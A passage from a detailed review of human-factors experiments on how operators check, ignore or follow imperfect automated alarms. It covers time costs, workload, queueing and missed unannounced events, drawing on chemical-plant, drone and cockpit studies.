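Checking also took time from the orders. In the three groups with a PPV of 0.5 or less, students sent an average of 60.51 correct orders per block, compared with 74.67 in the corresponding groups of the experiment without checking, a drop of 19%. The difference may not be entirely due to checking, because the researchers did not randomly assign students between the two experiments, and the maximum bonus was €15 in the later one and €8 in the earlier one. The drop fits the dilemma that Wiczorek and Manzey describe in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*: operators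 endanger safety if they ignore doubtful alarms, but get less done if they check them all.

Checking at low PPVs, which Manzey and colleagues call "over-checking", seems to have been a small mistake at most, judging by the points. A correct decision was worth 4 points more than a wrong one. At the pace of the students who couldn't check, 8 seconds would have produced about three-quarters of an order, or 1.1 points. Under the decision rule from the previous section, a check that gives up 1.1 points is worthwhile at PPVs between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. At a PPV of 0.1, each check would have earned about 0.7 points less than ignoring the alarm.

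The actual drop in orders implies a smaller loss per check, presumably because people worked faster between checks. The three groups received an average of about 48 alarms per block. If they checked every alarm and nothing else, a loss of 14 orders comes to about 0.44 points per check. With that loss, checking is the best choice when the PPV is between 0.11 and 0.89, and at a PPV of 0.1 a student earned almost as much by checking as by ignoring. These estimates are rough because they rely on a comparison between experiments and on average numbers of orders, but they make it hard to call the students' behaviour plainly irrational. In nearly all real plants, a miss is worse than a false alarm. If the experiment had penalised misses even slightly more than false alarms, checking every alarm would have been the better policy.

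### Longer checks and a third task

Another 60 students had to inspect two readings, temperature and pressure, to be sure about an alarm, which raised the time for a check to about 14 seconds. In that time, a student working at the pace of those who couldn't check would complete about 2 points' worth of orders, enough to make checking pointless unless the PPV was very close to 0.5. The students nevertheless checked only slightly less often overall than those with the shorter check, and checking remained the most common response at PPVs from 0.1 to 0.7. Only 3 of the 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. They averaged 58.98 correct orders in the single scored block, practically the same as the 58.78 in the first block with the shorter check.

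The last 60 students had the 8-second check again but also a third task, which was to replace the coolant in parts of the plant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order. A full cycle took at least 40 seconds and earned 7.5 points. This changed their behaviour considerably. At a PPV of 0.1, students now ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. At 0.7, students complied with most alarms without checking. Checking was the most common response only at 0.3 and 0.5.

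By the decision rule, a longer check and a busier operator should have similar effects, because both increase what the operator gives up by checking. With the coolant task added, students were earning about 1.7 points per 8 seconds from their other work, and they might have earned somewhat more without any checking. The 14-second check took time in which they could have earned about 2 points, so the two changes increased the loss by roughly similar amounts. Yet only the extra task made students much more selective about checking. They may have judged the loss by how busy they felt rather than by the points they gave up. Each experiment used different students, and averages from groups of 12 are uncertain, but in an earlier study Bliss and Dunn (2000) also found a stronger cry-wolf effect under a heavier workload.

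### Why people check doubtful alarms and accept likely ones

In all three experiments that let people check alarms, they treated the same 10% risk of error differently depending on the type of error. At a PPV of 0.9, they usually accepted a 10% risk of reworking a good container. At a PPV of 0.1, ignoring an alarm carried a 10% risk of letting a faulty container pass, and they preferred to check, at least until the coolant task made them too busy. Even then, they checked far more alarms at a PPV of 0.3 than at 0.7.

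Manzey and colleagues offer two explanations. The students may have felt that a miss was worse than a false alarm, regardless of how the two were scored, because they were playing the role of chemical plant operators. Or people may find it easier to forgive themselves for a mistake made by following an automated system than for one made by ignoring it, even when nothing dangerous is at stake.

Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, tested these explanations by removing the danger. Their participants did a low-risk monitoring task with an "assistant system" whose cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% for the other. People with the poor cues put a great deal of effort into checking them and people with the good cues did not, almost exactly as in the chemical plant. The asymmetry therefore does not require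 a feeling of danger. Rieger, Koob and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Responses to Alarm Systems*, suggest how it might arise. They fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide, and found that people needed less evidence to agree with an alarm system than to disagree with it.

However, a general preference for agreeing with the system does not fit how people treated green lights. With the 8-second check, students checked practically none of them when 98% were correct, but about 40% when 93% were correct. At a 7% risk of a miss, they often chose to check rather than agree with the system and let the container pass. Schuler describes a similar result from Gérard and Manzey (2010), who also simulated a chemical plant. Lowering the PPV from 0.9 to 0.7 reduced unchecked compliance by about 25%, while lowering the NPV only from 0.98 to 0.93 reduced reliance by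 as much. It seems more likely that people dislike missing something, or dislike doing nothing when action might be needed. The two are hard to separate because a miss in these tasks always comes from doing nothing.

Part of the asymmetry may also come from the design of the experiments. The researchers changed the PPV by changing the share of faulty containers, so the group at 0.9 received about 72 alarms per 100 containers and the group at 0.1 only about 42. Checking every alarm would therefore have been much more work at 0.9. The students at 0.9 also had good reason to spend their time checking green lights instead, since 59% of those were wrong. Complying was also unusually easy. It took a click or two, whereas complying with a real alarm may mean stopping a production line. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that this ease may have made people too ready to comply when the PPV was high.

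Perceived risk can still affect how much people check. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 students decide whether a blurred image contained the digit 3. The image disappeared after a second, and a cue showed the students an automated system's result. They could give up 2 points to look again for three seconds. A correct decision earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10. The points were the same for everyone, but half the students believed they were screening for cancer with an alarm system that gave red and green cues, while the other half believed they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid that gave cues in two shades of blue.

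Students in the cancer condition looked again more often, but the difference came almost entirely from those whose system was prone to false alarms, with a PPV of 0.6. The story made little difference for students whose system was prone to misses or made both errors equally often. In both conditions, students were more likely to recheck a cue indicating that no target was present. Wiczorek and Meyer think this may be because the task was still to find a 3, so overlooking one felt like a failure even when it was only labelled "tissue B". The same could be true of Günzler and Manzey's low-risk monitoring task. The experiment had about 12 students for each combination of system and story, and its PPVs never fell below 0.6, so it doesn't show how people who feel a real danger treat alarms that are nearly always false.

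In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) measured how much laboratory subjects would pay for warnings about an adverse event whose probability they knew. When the event was unlikely, the amount they would pay did not fall as much as it should have when false alarms became more costly. Neither attitudes to risk nor difficulties with probability fully explained this. The subjects were choosing warnings, not checking alarms, but they also seem to have given false alarms too little weight when critical events were rare, as they usually are in safety work.

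### Average check rates across studies

Schuler combined results from 22 studies in which people used an imperfect automated aid while doing another task. On average, people checked 59% of alarms and complied with 44% without checking. When the PPV was 10 percentage points higher, people checked about 5 points fewer alarms and complied with about 7 points more without checking. The two trend lines cross at a PPV of about 0.7, which Schuler interprets as the point where operators switch from checking to complying directly.

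The direction of these trends agrees with the chemical plant experiments, but the evidence for the crossing point is weak. The figures on checking alarms come from three papers with 21 data points, while those on unchecked compliance come from 12 papers with 93. The two averages add up to 103% even before counting ignored alarms, so they can't describe the same people. The crossing point therefore comes from comparing largely different studies, and it may not mark a switch that any group of operators made.

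Schuler also points out that an earlier meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon (2007) found that an imperfect aid did more good than harm above a threshold of about 0.7, and takes the agreement as a sign that operators check when they should. But that threshold is for how often an aid is right overall, which is different from the PPV. The best point to stop checking also depends on the stakes and on how much time and effort a check takes, so there is no reason to expect it to be the same everywhere. In the experiments of Manzey and colleagues, participants switched from checking to complying at a PPV between 0.7 and 0.9 when they had one other task, and between 0.5 and 0.7 when they had two.

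### A drone task in which checking did not pay

Schuler then ran an experiment with 125 students who acted as drone operators. In each of 100 ten-second trials, they used a joystick to hold a drifting circle on a target, for up to 10 points. At the start of each trial, an automated aid reported whether the drone's camera images showed a person who posed a threat. The student could accept the report, reject it or switch to the images, which always showed whether there was a threat. The screen showed either the images or the tracking task, so students could not see the circle while they checked the images. They earned up to 5 points for a correct decision about the threat, with a deduction for slow detection, and nothing for a wrong one.

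The aid had the same hit rate and false alarm rate as the alarm system in the chemical plant. Five groups of 25 students worked with PPVs from 0.18 to 0.67. Unlike the students in the plant, they were not told these figures and had to learn them from experience, but they got feedback on their accuracy and score after every trial.

Schuler estimated that a check lost students an average of 3.97 tracking points, so checking was never the best choice under the decision rule. Students should have ignored every alarm in the three groups with a PPV below 0.5 and complied with every alarm in the other two. At a PPV of 0.18, ignoring an alarm earned 4.1 points on average, while checking it left about 1 of the 5 points at stake after the tracking loss. Students moved towards the recommended behaviour during the session but remained far from it, as the table shows.

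| PPV | Checked, first quarter | Checked, last quarter | Ignored, first quarter | Ignored, last quarter | Complied unchecked, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 66% | 59% | 8% | 36% | 6% |
| 0.33 | 63% | 54% | 5% | 28% | 18% |
| 0.46 | 85% | 65% | 0% | 5% | 29% |
| 0.57 | 65% | 40% | 5% | 7% | 53% |
| 0.67 | 65% | 44% | 2% | 2% | 54% |

After 75 trials with feedback, students still checked between 40% and 65% of alarms. They checked most at a PPV of 0.46, where an alarm was least useful for deciding what to do. This is closer to what Manzey and colleagues had expected. Individual students again differed widely. In the last quarter at a PPV of 0.18, 10 of the 25 students checked more than 90% of alarms, while 6 ignored more than 90%. Across all five groups, 59 students checked nearly every alarm in the first quarter and 45 still did in the last.

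The figure of 3.97 is an uncertain estimate of how much a check lowers the tracking score. Schuler compared scores in trials where students chose to check with those where they chose not to, and these trials differ in other ways. Students checked less as the session went on and also got better at tracking. In the group with a PPV of 0.18, the average tracking score rose from 5.7 points per trial in the first quarter to 7.4 in the last. Trials without a check therefore came more often from later in the session, when students were more practised, which inflates the estimate. Weak trackers may also have checked more than strong ones, which would inflate it further. But students may have preferred to check when the circle happened to be steady, which would make the estimate too low. An experimenter could avoid these problems by deciding at random which trials allow a check.

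The conclusion that people checked too much at the lowest PPVs would hold even if the estimate of the points lost by checking were fairly far off. At a PPV of 0.18, checking would be the best response only if it took away less than 0.9 points. If it actually took away 2 points, about half the estimate, checking would be the best response in the two middle groups, at 0.46 and 0.57, but still not in the other three.

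### Why some students ignored alarms they could check

The two sets of experiments gave conflicting evidence about the cry-wolf effect. In the chemical plant task, students hardly ever ignored an alarm when they had one other task and an easy way to check, even if 90% of alarms were false. In the drone task, students with a PPV of 0.18 ended up ignoring more than a third of their alarms without looking. Students also ignored alarms less often from one block to the next in the plant task, but more often as the drone session went on.

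Workload is one likely reason. An order for chemicals stayed on the screen for 15 seconds, so a student could often make a quick check and still complete the order. The circle in the drone task drifted all the time, and every second spent on the images reduced the score. When Manzey and colleagues added the coolant task, their students also began to ignore alarms at a PPV of 0.1. This is the best evidence on the effect of workload, because the alarm system, the check and the instructions stayed the same.

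The payoffs also differed. By the estimates above, an 8-second check in the plant used up between 11% and 30% of what a correct decision could gain, while a check in the drone task used up 79%. A wrong decision lost 2 points in the plant but earned nothing in the drone task, and people may try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain of the same size. The larger share of the gain used up by checking in the drone task could explain the whole difference in results if people responded to it as the rule prescribes. This is doubtful, because the 14-second check used up about half of the possible gain in terms of time and still had little effect.

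Students in the plant may not have noticed how much the longer check set them back, because they never saw how many orders a particular check had displaced. Drone students saw their score after each trial, so those who had looked at the images could see at once how badly their tracking had gone. The feedback also showed whether an ignored alarm had been false, so students whose alarms had a low PPV could learn within a few dozen trials that ignoring them was usually right.

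But feedback about correctness does not always make people disregard poor advice. In the simulated quality-control task described earlier, Wiczorek and Meyer gave half of their 80 students feedback after every decision. The feedback led students to rely more on an alarm system that spotted faults better than they did, but it did not stop them from using one that was worse. These students judged the products by eye and had no separate check to perform, so the result applies only indirectly here. Still, it suggests that the visible loss of tracking points may have mattered more than learning that the alarms were false.

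Whether people knew the PPV probably explains little of the disagreement. In another drone experiment, with 78 students and a PPV of 0.67, Schuler told two groups how often the aid was right and left a third to find out for itself. All three groups started by checking about 65% of alarms and ended at 40% to 43%. The informed students settled into their habits somewhat sooner.

No experiment has varied workload, feedback and payoffs separately with the same task, so their relative importance remains uncertain. The results best fit the view that people check by default, and stop when other work is pressing and they can see what they lose by checking. If so, operators with time to spare will check nearly every alarm, however poor the alarms are, but busy operators will start to ignore them at times when nobody else is likely to be free to check either.

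## Time spent checking and the cost to other tasks

An operator who leaves other work to check an alarm loses at least the time the check takes. For one operator and one alarm system, the share of working time that goes to checking is easy to calculate:

share of time = alarms per minute × seconds per check / 60

### A time budget

In the chemical plant experiments, about six containers a minute reached the inspection point. In the group with a PPV of 0.1, 5% of the containers were faulty. The alarm system's hit rate of 0.8 gives 6 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.24 true alarms a minute, and its false alarm rate of 0.4 gives 6 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 2.28 false alarms, for a total of about 2.5 a minute. An operator who checked every alarm would spend 34% of the time checking with the 8-second check and 59% with the 14-second check. About nine-tenths of that checking time would go to false alarms. These percentages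 are calculated from the experiments' settings, not measured from what the students did.

Nearly all of this work comes from the normal containers. If the plant never produced a faulty one, an operator with the 8-second check would still spend 32% of the time on alarms. Halving the false alarm rate to 0.2 would cut the share of time spent on alarms from 34% to 18%. In the group where 81% of containers were faulty, about 4.3 alarms arrived each minute. Checking them all at 14 seconds each would have taken 101% of the time, so those students had to either act on some alarms without checking them or ignore them.

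Checking can reduce an operator's other work by less than the share of time it takes. In the three groups with a PPV of 0.5 or less, checking everything at 8 seconds each would take about 38% of the time, but the students sent only 19% fewer orders than those who couldn't check. The ordering task left some gaps for checking that continuous work would not, because the next request appeared three seconds after each order unless the student asked for it sooner.

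The budget can also be too low, because people need time to find their place again after an interruption. In a dissertation on cockpit alerts, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into a Multi-Task Situations*, Colcombe (2006) counts this recovery time as part of the loss from every alarm, even one that the pilot only verifies. Assuming it took three seconds to get back to work, each 8-second check would use up 11 seconds, and the share would rise from 34% to 46%.

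### How waiting grows

Alarms rarely arrive at even intervals, so some will sound while the operator is still checking an earlier one. Suppose they arrive at random, each check takes s seconds, and the operator checks them in order of arrival before doing anything else. If ρ is the share of time spent checking, queueing theory gives the average wait before a check begins:

wait = ρ × s / (2 × (1 − ρ))

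Alarms also interrupt the other work, so it takes longer. A task that needs T seconds of attention, started when no alarm is waiting, takes T / (1 − ρ) seconds on average. The table uses 8-second checks and a task that needs one minute of attention.

| Share of time spent checking | Alarms per minute | Average wait before a check | Time to finish a one-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 2.5 | 2 seconds | 1.5 minutes |
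| 50% | 3.8 | 4 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 70% | 5.3 | 9 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| 80% | 6.0 | 16 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 90% | 6.8 | 36 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 95% | 7.1 | 76 seconds | 20 minutes |

Two or three more alarms a minute make little difference to an operator with plenty of time, but a large difference to one who is already busy. The same is true of longer checks. At 2.5 alarms a minute, lengthening each check from 8 to 14 seconds raises the average wait from 2 seconds to 10. True alarms wait as long as false ones, since the operator can't tell them apart until the check. The waits would be longer still if some checks took much longer than others or if alarms came in bursts. The model does not apply to the plant experiments, where containers came at a fairly steady pace and moved on after five seconds if the student did nothing.

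Cummings and Guerlain (2007) concluded in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* that operators' performance is likely to drop significantly once they are busy for more than about 70% of the time. They had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight while also doing secondary tasks. Each person managed 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, participants did worse on three performance measures and were less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain noted a similar decline among air traffic controllers handling 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

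The 70% figure is best treated as a rule of thumb from one kind of work, because waits in the queue grow faster and faster as the operator gets busier, with no sudden change at 70%. The figure covers all of the operator's work, so if other tasks take up 40% of the time, only 30% is left for alarms. That allows about 2.3 checks a minute at 8 seconds each, or 1.3 at 14 seconds. The plant's 2.5 alarms a minute would exceed both limits.

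### Losses while no alarm is sounding

False alarms may also draw attention away from other tasks if operators keep glancing at the raw data while the system is silent. Dixon and Wickens (2006) studied this with pilots who flew a simulated drone between waypoints, searched for targets and watched four gauges for system failures. An imperfect alarm helped them with the gauges, which had red and green zones and took little thought to read. According to Dixon and colleagues, more misses reduced only the pilots' reliance on silence, while more false alarms seemed to reduce both that reliance and compliance with alarms. But the measures of the other tasks were too insensitive to give strong evidence. Colcombe, by contrast, summarizes the same work as showing that false alarms made pilots rely on silence more, as if they assumed that a system with so many false alarms would miss little.

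Dixon and colleagues then ran an experiment with a continuous measure of the other task. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the gauge's value fell outside a permitted range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The instructions gave the two tasks equal priority. Each of the 80 scored trials lasted 30 seconds, and half contained a failure.

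One group had no alarm system, one had a perfect system, and two had systems that were right in 60% of trials. The system biased towards false alarms caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal trials, which gives a PPV of 0.56. The system biased towards misses gave no false alarms but caught only 8 of the 40 failures.

The researchers measured tracking only in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The average error was 243 in the group with false alarms and 182 in the group with misses. The reported averages were 98 for the group with no system and 131 for the group with a perfect one, but the researchers also write that the perfect system seemed to improve tracking, so these two numbers were probably swapped.

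On either reading, students with frequent false alarms had at least 1.8 times the tracking error of students with no alarm system. The evidence for this comparison is a little indirect, because the statistical test compared the unaided group with both imperfect systems together. The difference between false alarms and misses was not statistically reliable. Still, the students had no alarm to check during those seconds, so this loss would be in addition to anything in the time budget.

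The false alarms also made students worse at the task the alarm system was meant to support. Students with the system took an average of 1.9 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.8 seconds for those without it, and they were worse at telling failures from normal readings (a d′ of 2.04 compared with 3.03). They agreed with 35% of the false alarms, even though they could read the gauge themselves.

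### The dispute over false alarms and reliance

This alarm system never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Their poor tracking suggests that they kept looking at it, which Dixon and colleagues interpret as a loss of reliance. Besides the earlier explanation that people notice false alarms more easily, the researchers suggest that frequent alarms may disrupt attention generally, or that students looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm.

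These students had good reason to work out the permitted range in advance, because checking an alarm required mental arithmetic and an alarm sounded in 72 of the 80 trials. A student who did this might track badly even while trusting completely that silence meant nothing was wrong. Dixon and colleagues point out that these students took longer to decide after an alarm, which seems to be evidence against preparation, but they might have taken even longer without it.

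In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues recorded where pilots looked while flying a simulated drone with no automated monitor, a perfect one, or one that was 60% reliable and biased towards either false alarms or misses. Dixon and colleagues report that frequent false alarms shifted the pilots' gaze towards the raw data and away from other tasks, although the study had little statistical power. In Colcombe's account, the pilots with more false alarms were slower to look at the gauges and then looked for longer to verify the alarm, which would be ordinary checking with no loss of reliance.

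The plant experiments suggest the opposite. When students couldn't check, everyone in the three groups with the most accurate green lights left at least 90% of those lights unanswered, even though 50% to 90% of their alarms were false. Manzey and colleagues take this as evidence that compliance and reliance are largely separate. However, the researchers varied both false alarms and green-light accuracy by changing the share of faulty containers, so the groups with the most false alarms also had the most accurate green lights. The better green lights could have hidden any harm from the false alarms.

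Preparation can't explain the earlier finding by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler that students stopped using green cues when a quarter of the red ones were false, because those students had only one task and saw the cue before each image. So false alarms probably reduce reliance in some conditions, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The tracking losses that Dixon and colleagues found may have had more than one cause.

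### When a lower threshold helps the other task

Wickens and Colcombe explain that a lower alarm threshold causes more interruptions, but the system also misses fewer events, so the operator can spend less time watching the raw data between alarms.

In the plant with the 8-second check, raising the threshold until the hit rate fell to 0.5 would cut the alarms from 2.5 to about 0.9 a minute, and the time spent checking from 34% to about 12%. But the system would miss half of all faults. If the operator then began spending about a quarter of the remaining time looking for missed faults, the entire saving would disappear.

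In the cockpit experiments described earlier, pilots did better on both tasks with the lower threshold. Wickens and Colcombe report that the average tracking error fell 11%, from 273.7 with the neutral threshold to 244.7 with the lower one. The pilots' sensitivity to traffic conflicts rose from a d′ of 1.89 to 3.38, although the alert's own sensitivity hardly changed. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large gain, but they suggest that pilots who hesitated longer before responding saw the aircraft get closer, which made a conflict easier to judge.

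They attribute the better tracking to greater reliance, since pilots with fewer misses to worry about could spend less time watching the traffic display. Colcombe's dissertation reports the same two experiments and adds eye-tracking data that do not fit this explanation well. Pilots looked at the tracking task about 53% of the time and the traffic display about 28%, and these shares did not differ reliably between thresholds. Colcombe suggests that the lower threshold freed mental capacity without changing where pilots looked, but the experiments did not measure mental capacity directly. The dissertation's abstract says that more false alarms led to worse tracking, but its results show the opposite.

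These results conflict less with those of Dixon and colleagues than they seem to. The lower cockpit threshold produced only 6 more false alarms in 80 events and 6 fewer misses, while the students with the difficult gauge had 32 false alarms in 80 trials. The cockpit experiments also had no group without an alert, so they can't show whether either threshold was better for tracking than no alert. Because each threshold had its own experiment with 12 pilots, differences between the two groups may have contributed to the result.

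Other studies of thresholds often leave out the concurrent task. Colcombe describes a driving experiment by Lee and colleagues (2002) in which distracted drivers had 80% fewer collisions with early collision warnings, which tend to produce more false alarms, than with no warning. The researchers measured how drivers responded to the hazard but not how well they kept to their lane, so the experiment could not have detected whether early warnings made the rest of the driving worse.

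### Which task suffers

Instructions and payoffs partly determine which task people prioritize. Wickens and Colcombe told their pilots to give tracking slightly more weight than traffic, as pilots do in real flight. In the drone task, where tracking earned more points than detecting threats, Schuler found that students gave up some accuracy on threats to focus more on tracking.

The payoffs in the chemical plant had a similar effect. When Manzey and colleagues added the coolant task, students sent an average of 49.7 correct orders, compared with 59.0 in the experiment with 14-second checks and no coolant task. The lost orders were worth about 14 points, but students earned about 88 from the coolant task. They also checked fewer alarms. In all three experiments with checks, the number of orders did not differ reliably between PPV groups, even though the groups received very different numbers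 of alarms. Students may have limited their checking to keep up with their orders. However, with only 12 to 16 people per group, the experiments could have missed moderate differences.

*The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007) drew on 20 studies and found that people generally did worse with an automated aid than without one when the aid was less than about 70% reliable. They often kept depending on it anyway when they were busy, apparently to protect their other tasks. This can be a reasonable choice, since accepting a few more errors on the alarms may let someone keep an aircraft steady, but it would look like a mistake if only the alarm task were scored.

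The 70% threshold applies to how often an aid is right overall, so a designer can't use it to decide whether a real alarm system will take up too much of the operator's time. That depends on how many alarms the system gives and how long they take to check.

Tasks interfere more when they need the same senses or the same kind of thinking. Colcombe tested this in two further experiments, each with 12 pilots and the lower cockpit threshold. Instead of tracking, the pilots received current and desired values for heading, altitude and airspeed, and had ten seconds to work out the three differences before answering. In one experiment they heard the numbers and had to remember them, while in the other the numbers stayed on a screen. Pilots got about 86% of the answers right when they heard the numbers and 98% when they saw them. They also judged traffic conflicts better with the numbers on screen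 (d′ of 3.72, compared with 2.56).

An operator doing a visual task can hear a spoken alert without looking away. With the neutral threshold, spoken alerts helped pilots detect conflicts and did not make their tracking worse. With the lower threshold, which gave more alerts, tracking error was slightly higher with spoken alerts than with visual ones (250 compared with 239), though the difference was only marginally significant. Sounds capture attention well, and Wickens and Colcombe suggest that this becomes a disadvantage as the number of alerts rises.

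The timing of the interruption also matters. When the numbers were on screen, Colcombe's pilots took an average of 4.9 seconds to respond to conflicts if the alert came early in the arithmetic, 6.4 seconds if it came in the middle and 11.2 seconds if it came near the end. The timing did not affect the accuracy of their arithmetic. They seem to have finished the arithmetic before turning to the traffic. When they had to remember spoken numbers, a late spoken alert slowed their response to the traffic and also made their arithmetic less accurate.

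## Missing events that no alarm announces

Poorer performance on an assigned task is easy to see because somebody scores the task. But much of what goes wrong at work falls outside any assigned task. For example, a pump begins to sound different, or a patient who isn't on a monitor turns pale. Nothing alerts operators to such events, so they notice them only if they have attention to spare, and frequent alarms take up a good deal of their attention.

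### What steers attention

Christopher Wickens, whose experiments with pilots appear in the previous section, worked with several colleagues on a model of how pilots and drivers divide their gaze. They called it SEEV after its four factors: salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its simplest form, the model gives each place a person could look at a score:

score = s × salience − ef × effort + ex × expectancy + v × value

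People look more often at places with higher scores. Salience is how strongly something stands out, for example by flashing. Effort is the work of getting to the information, from a small eye movement to a walk across the plant. Expectancy is how often the person expects something new there, and value is how much that new information would matter. The small letters are weights for the four factors. An ideal observer would choose where to look mainly by expectancy and value, but real people also look at bright things that don't matter and neglect useful ones that are hard to reach.

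An alarm has nearly every property that draws attention. Designers make it loud or red, so it is salient. Hearing it takes no effort, and an operator who decides to check it knows exactly where to look. Expectancy is also high, since the simulated chemical plant produced an alarm about every 24 seconds at a PPV of 0.1. Checking has value because it is part of the job, and an operator who ignores a true alarm will have to explain why.

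An unannounced event may be faint and could be anywhere, so operators have to search everywhere to find it. They also learn that searching rarely finds anything. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people give up a search sooner when targets are rare. Even if the event matters enormously, its importance can't guide operators' eyes to the right place before they know about it.

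False alarms should gradually lower the value of checking an alarm, which is one way to describe the cry-wolf effect. But a poor alarm can still be the best place to look. With a PPV of 0.1, one check in ten finds something. Suppose a look round the plant takes as long and finds something once in 1,000 times. Unless the unannounced event is more than 100 times as serious, the operator is right to check the alarm first. The same reasoning applies to every later alarm, so if alarms and assigned tasks fill the whole shift, the operator never looks round the plant.

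### Looking elsewhere and looking without seeing

An operator can miss an event by looking elsewhere when it happens, and short events are easier to miss this way. In the plant with 2.5 alarms a minute and 8-second checks, an event visible for 3 seconds falls entirely within a check if it begins in the first 5 seconds of that check. If the operator checked every alarm and saw nothing else meanwhile, this would happen to about 21% of such events. With 14-second checks, the figure would be about 46%. An event visible for a minute outlasts a single check of either length.

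People miss long-lasting events too, because they can look straight at something without noticing it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and they call failing to notice a clearly audible sound inattentional deafness. In both cases, the person's senses work normally but their attention is on something else. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) mentions an airliner crash in which the crew were occupied with a red light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged.

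Moving a display closer to the operator's other work makes it easier to look at, but may not make the operator notice what it shows. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) describe two unsuccessful attempts to improve people's monitoring of an automated task by putting it in the centre of the screen. Similarly, eye-tracking can show that someone never looked at a gauge, but not that someone who looked took in the reading.

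### Cues that draw people away from other targets

Cueing experiments test whether a signal that points to one thing makes people miss another. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people, eight of them from the military, searched images of hilly terrain for tanks, soldiers and land mines while also doing a monitoring task. For half of the targets, an arrow showed which way to turn and became a marker when the target came into view. Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, which participants were told to report before anything else.

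The cues helped people find the ordinary targets but made them more likely to miss the device. In SEEV terms, the cue's salience and the expectation of an ordinary target outweighed the device's much higher value, even though the instructions had stated that value. People missed the device less often when the marker appeared over the target's position in the scene than when the arrow and marker stayed in the middle of their view.

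Something other than narrowed attention may explain this result. Smith and colleagues describe satisfaction of search, in which people stop looking once they have found a target. People may also assume that the cueing system has already found everything. Either could explain why participants overlooked the device after following a cue to a tank. But an operator who checks a false alarm has found nothing, so they have less reason to stop looking. If satisfaction of search explains most of these misses, true alarms should make people miss other things more often than false alarms do.

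In a later dissertation, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) again found that cues drew attention away from unexpected targets, and that the effect depended on how reliable the cues were. Results with accurate cues may therefore not hold for alarms that are nearly always false.

Newer experiments have had mixed results. A doctoral thesis, *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024), found that informative cues impaired the search for uncued targets both on a screen and in virtual reality. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments with a design close to Yeh's, using a desktop display, an augmented-reality headset and a moving scene in virtual reality. People looked for a routine target, with or without a cue, and for a less expected priority target that was never cued. Cues made the search more efficient,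 and people tended to follow them even when they pointed to the wrong object, but there was only a trend towards missing the priority target. Cues probably do make people more likely to miss uncued targets, but the effect seems less dependable than the early work suggested.

In *Effects of cues on target search behavior*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues (2015) studied cues that were more like ordinary alarms because they were imperfect. Participants inspected 25 items in a five-by-five grid and judged whether each was intact or faulty. In half of the blocks, cues marked items as probably faulty or probably intact. Eye-tracking showed that people mainly scanned the cued items and tended to look at them for longer. Their decisions improved overall, so this was a sensible way to divide their time. But a fault that the cueing system misses is among the items people inspect least, and only a person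 could catch it.

A cue in the wrong place can do more damage. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) summarizes an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which visual cues for hazards in road videos were right only half the time. People found hazards faster when the cue was right, but were much less accurate at saying where the hazard was when the cue pointed elsewhere. An operator who attends to a false alarm while a real event happens elsewhere is in a similar position.

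### Alarms that people fail to notice

An operator who is busy enough can miss even a loud alarm. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit* (2014), Dehais and colleagues had 28 pilots each make two landings in a flight simulator, one in calm conditions and one with windshear, a sudden change in wind that can be dangerous near the ground. An alarm signalling a landing gear problem sounded during both landings, according to Université Laval's *Des pilotes durs d'oreille* (2014). All 28 pilots noticed the alarm in calm conditions, but with windshear, 11 of them (39%) neither reported it nor reacted appropriately.

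Only three of those 11 had flown the calm landing first. The other eight met the windshear before they had heard the alarm in the simulator. Expectation therefore seems to affect whether pilots notice even a loud sound, and the researchers suggest training pilots with specific cases. An event with no alarm is usually fainter than an alarm and no more expected, so busy operators would presumably miss it at least as often. But the pilots were handling an emergency, which takes more attention than a routine check.

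Zhang, Yang and Li (2025), in *Attentional Selection and Allocation to Alarm Signals in Complex Environments*, used brain recordings to study the same competition. In the alarm task, ten shapes appeared around the edge of a screen for a tenth of a second, and participants had to find the one rectangle and say which way its opening faced. About 200 milliseconds after a target appears on one side, the voltage over the back of the head becomes more negative on the opposite side. Researchers take this as a sign that attention has shifted to the target.

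In the first experiment, 49 people responded only to the alarm task. Those with a stronger brain signal answered faster, although the signal accounted for only about 12% of the variation in speed. In the second, another 49 people first worked out whether an object in a three-dimensional scene was to the left or right of a simulated person. They responded more slowly to the alarm after a hard puzzle, and the brain signal no longer predicted their speed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people shift attention from alarms to their main task as it gets harder. If both draw on the same limited attention, demanding checks should also take attention from other things, but the experiments did not test this.

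### Drivers who ignored unreliable warnings

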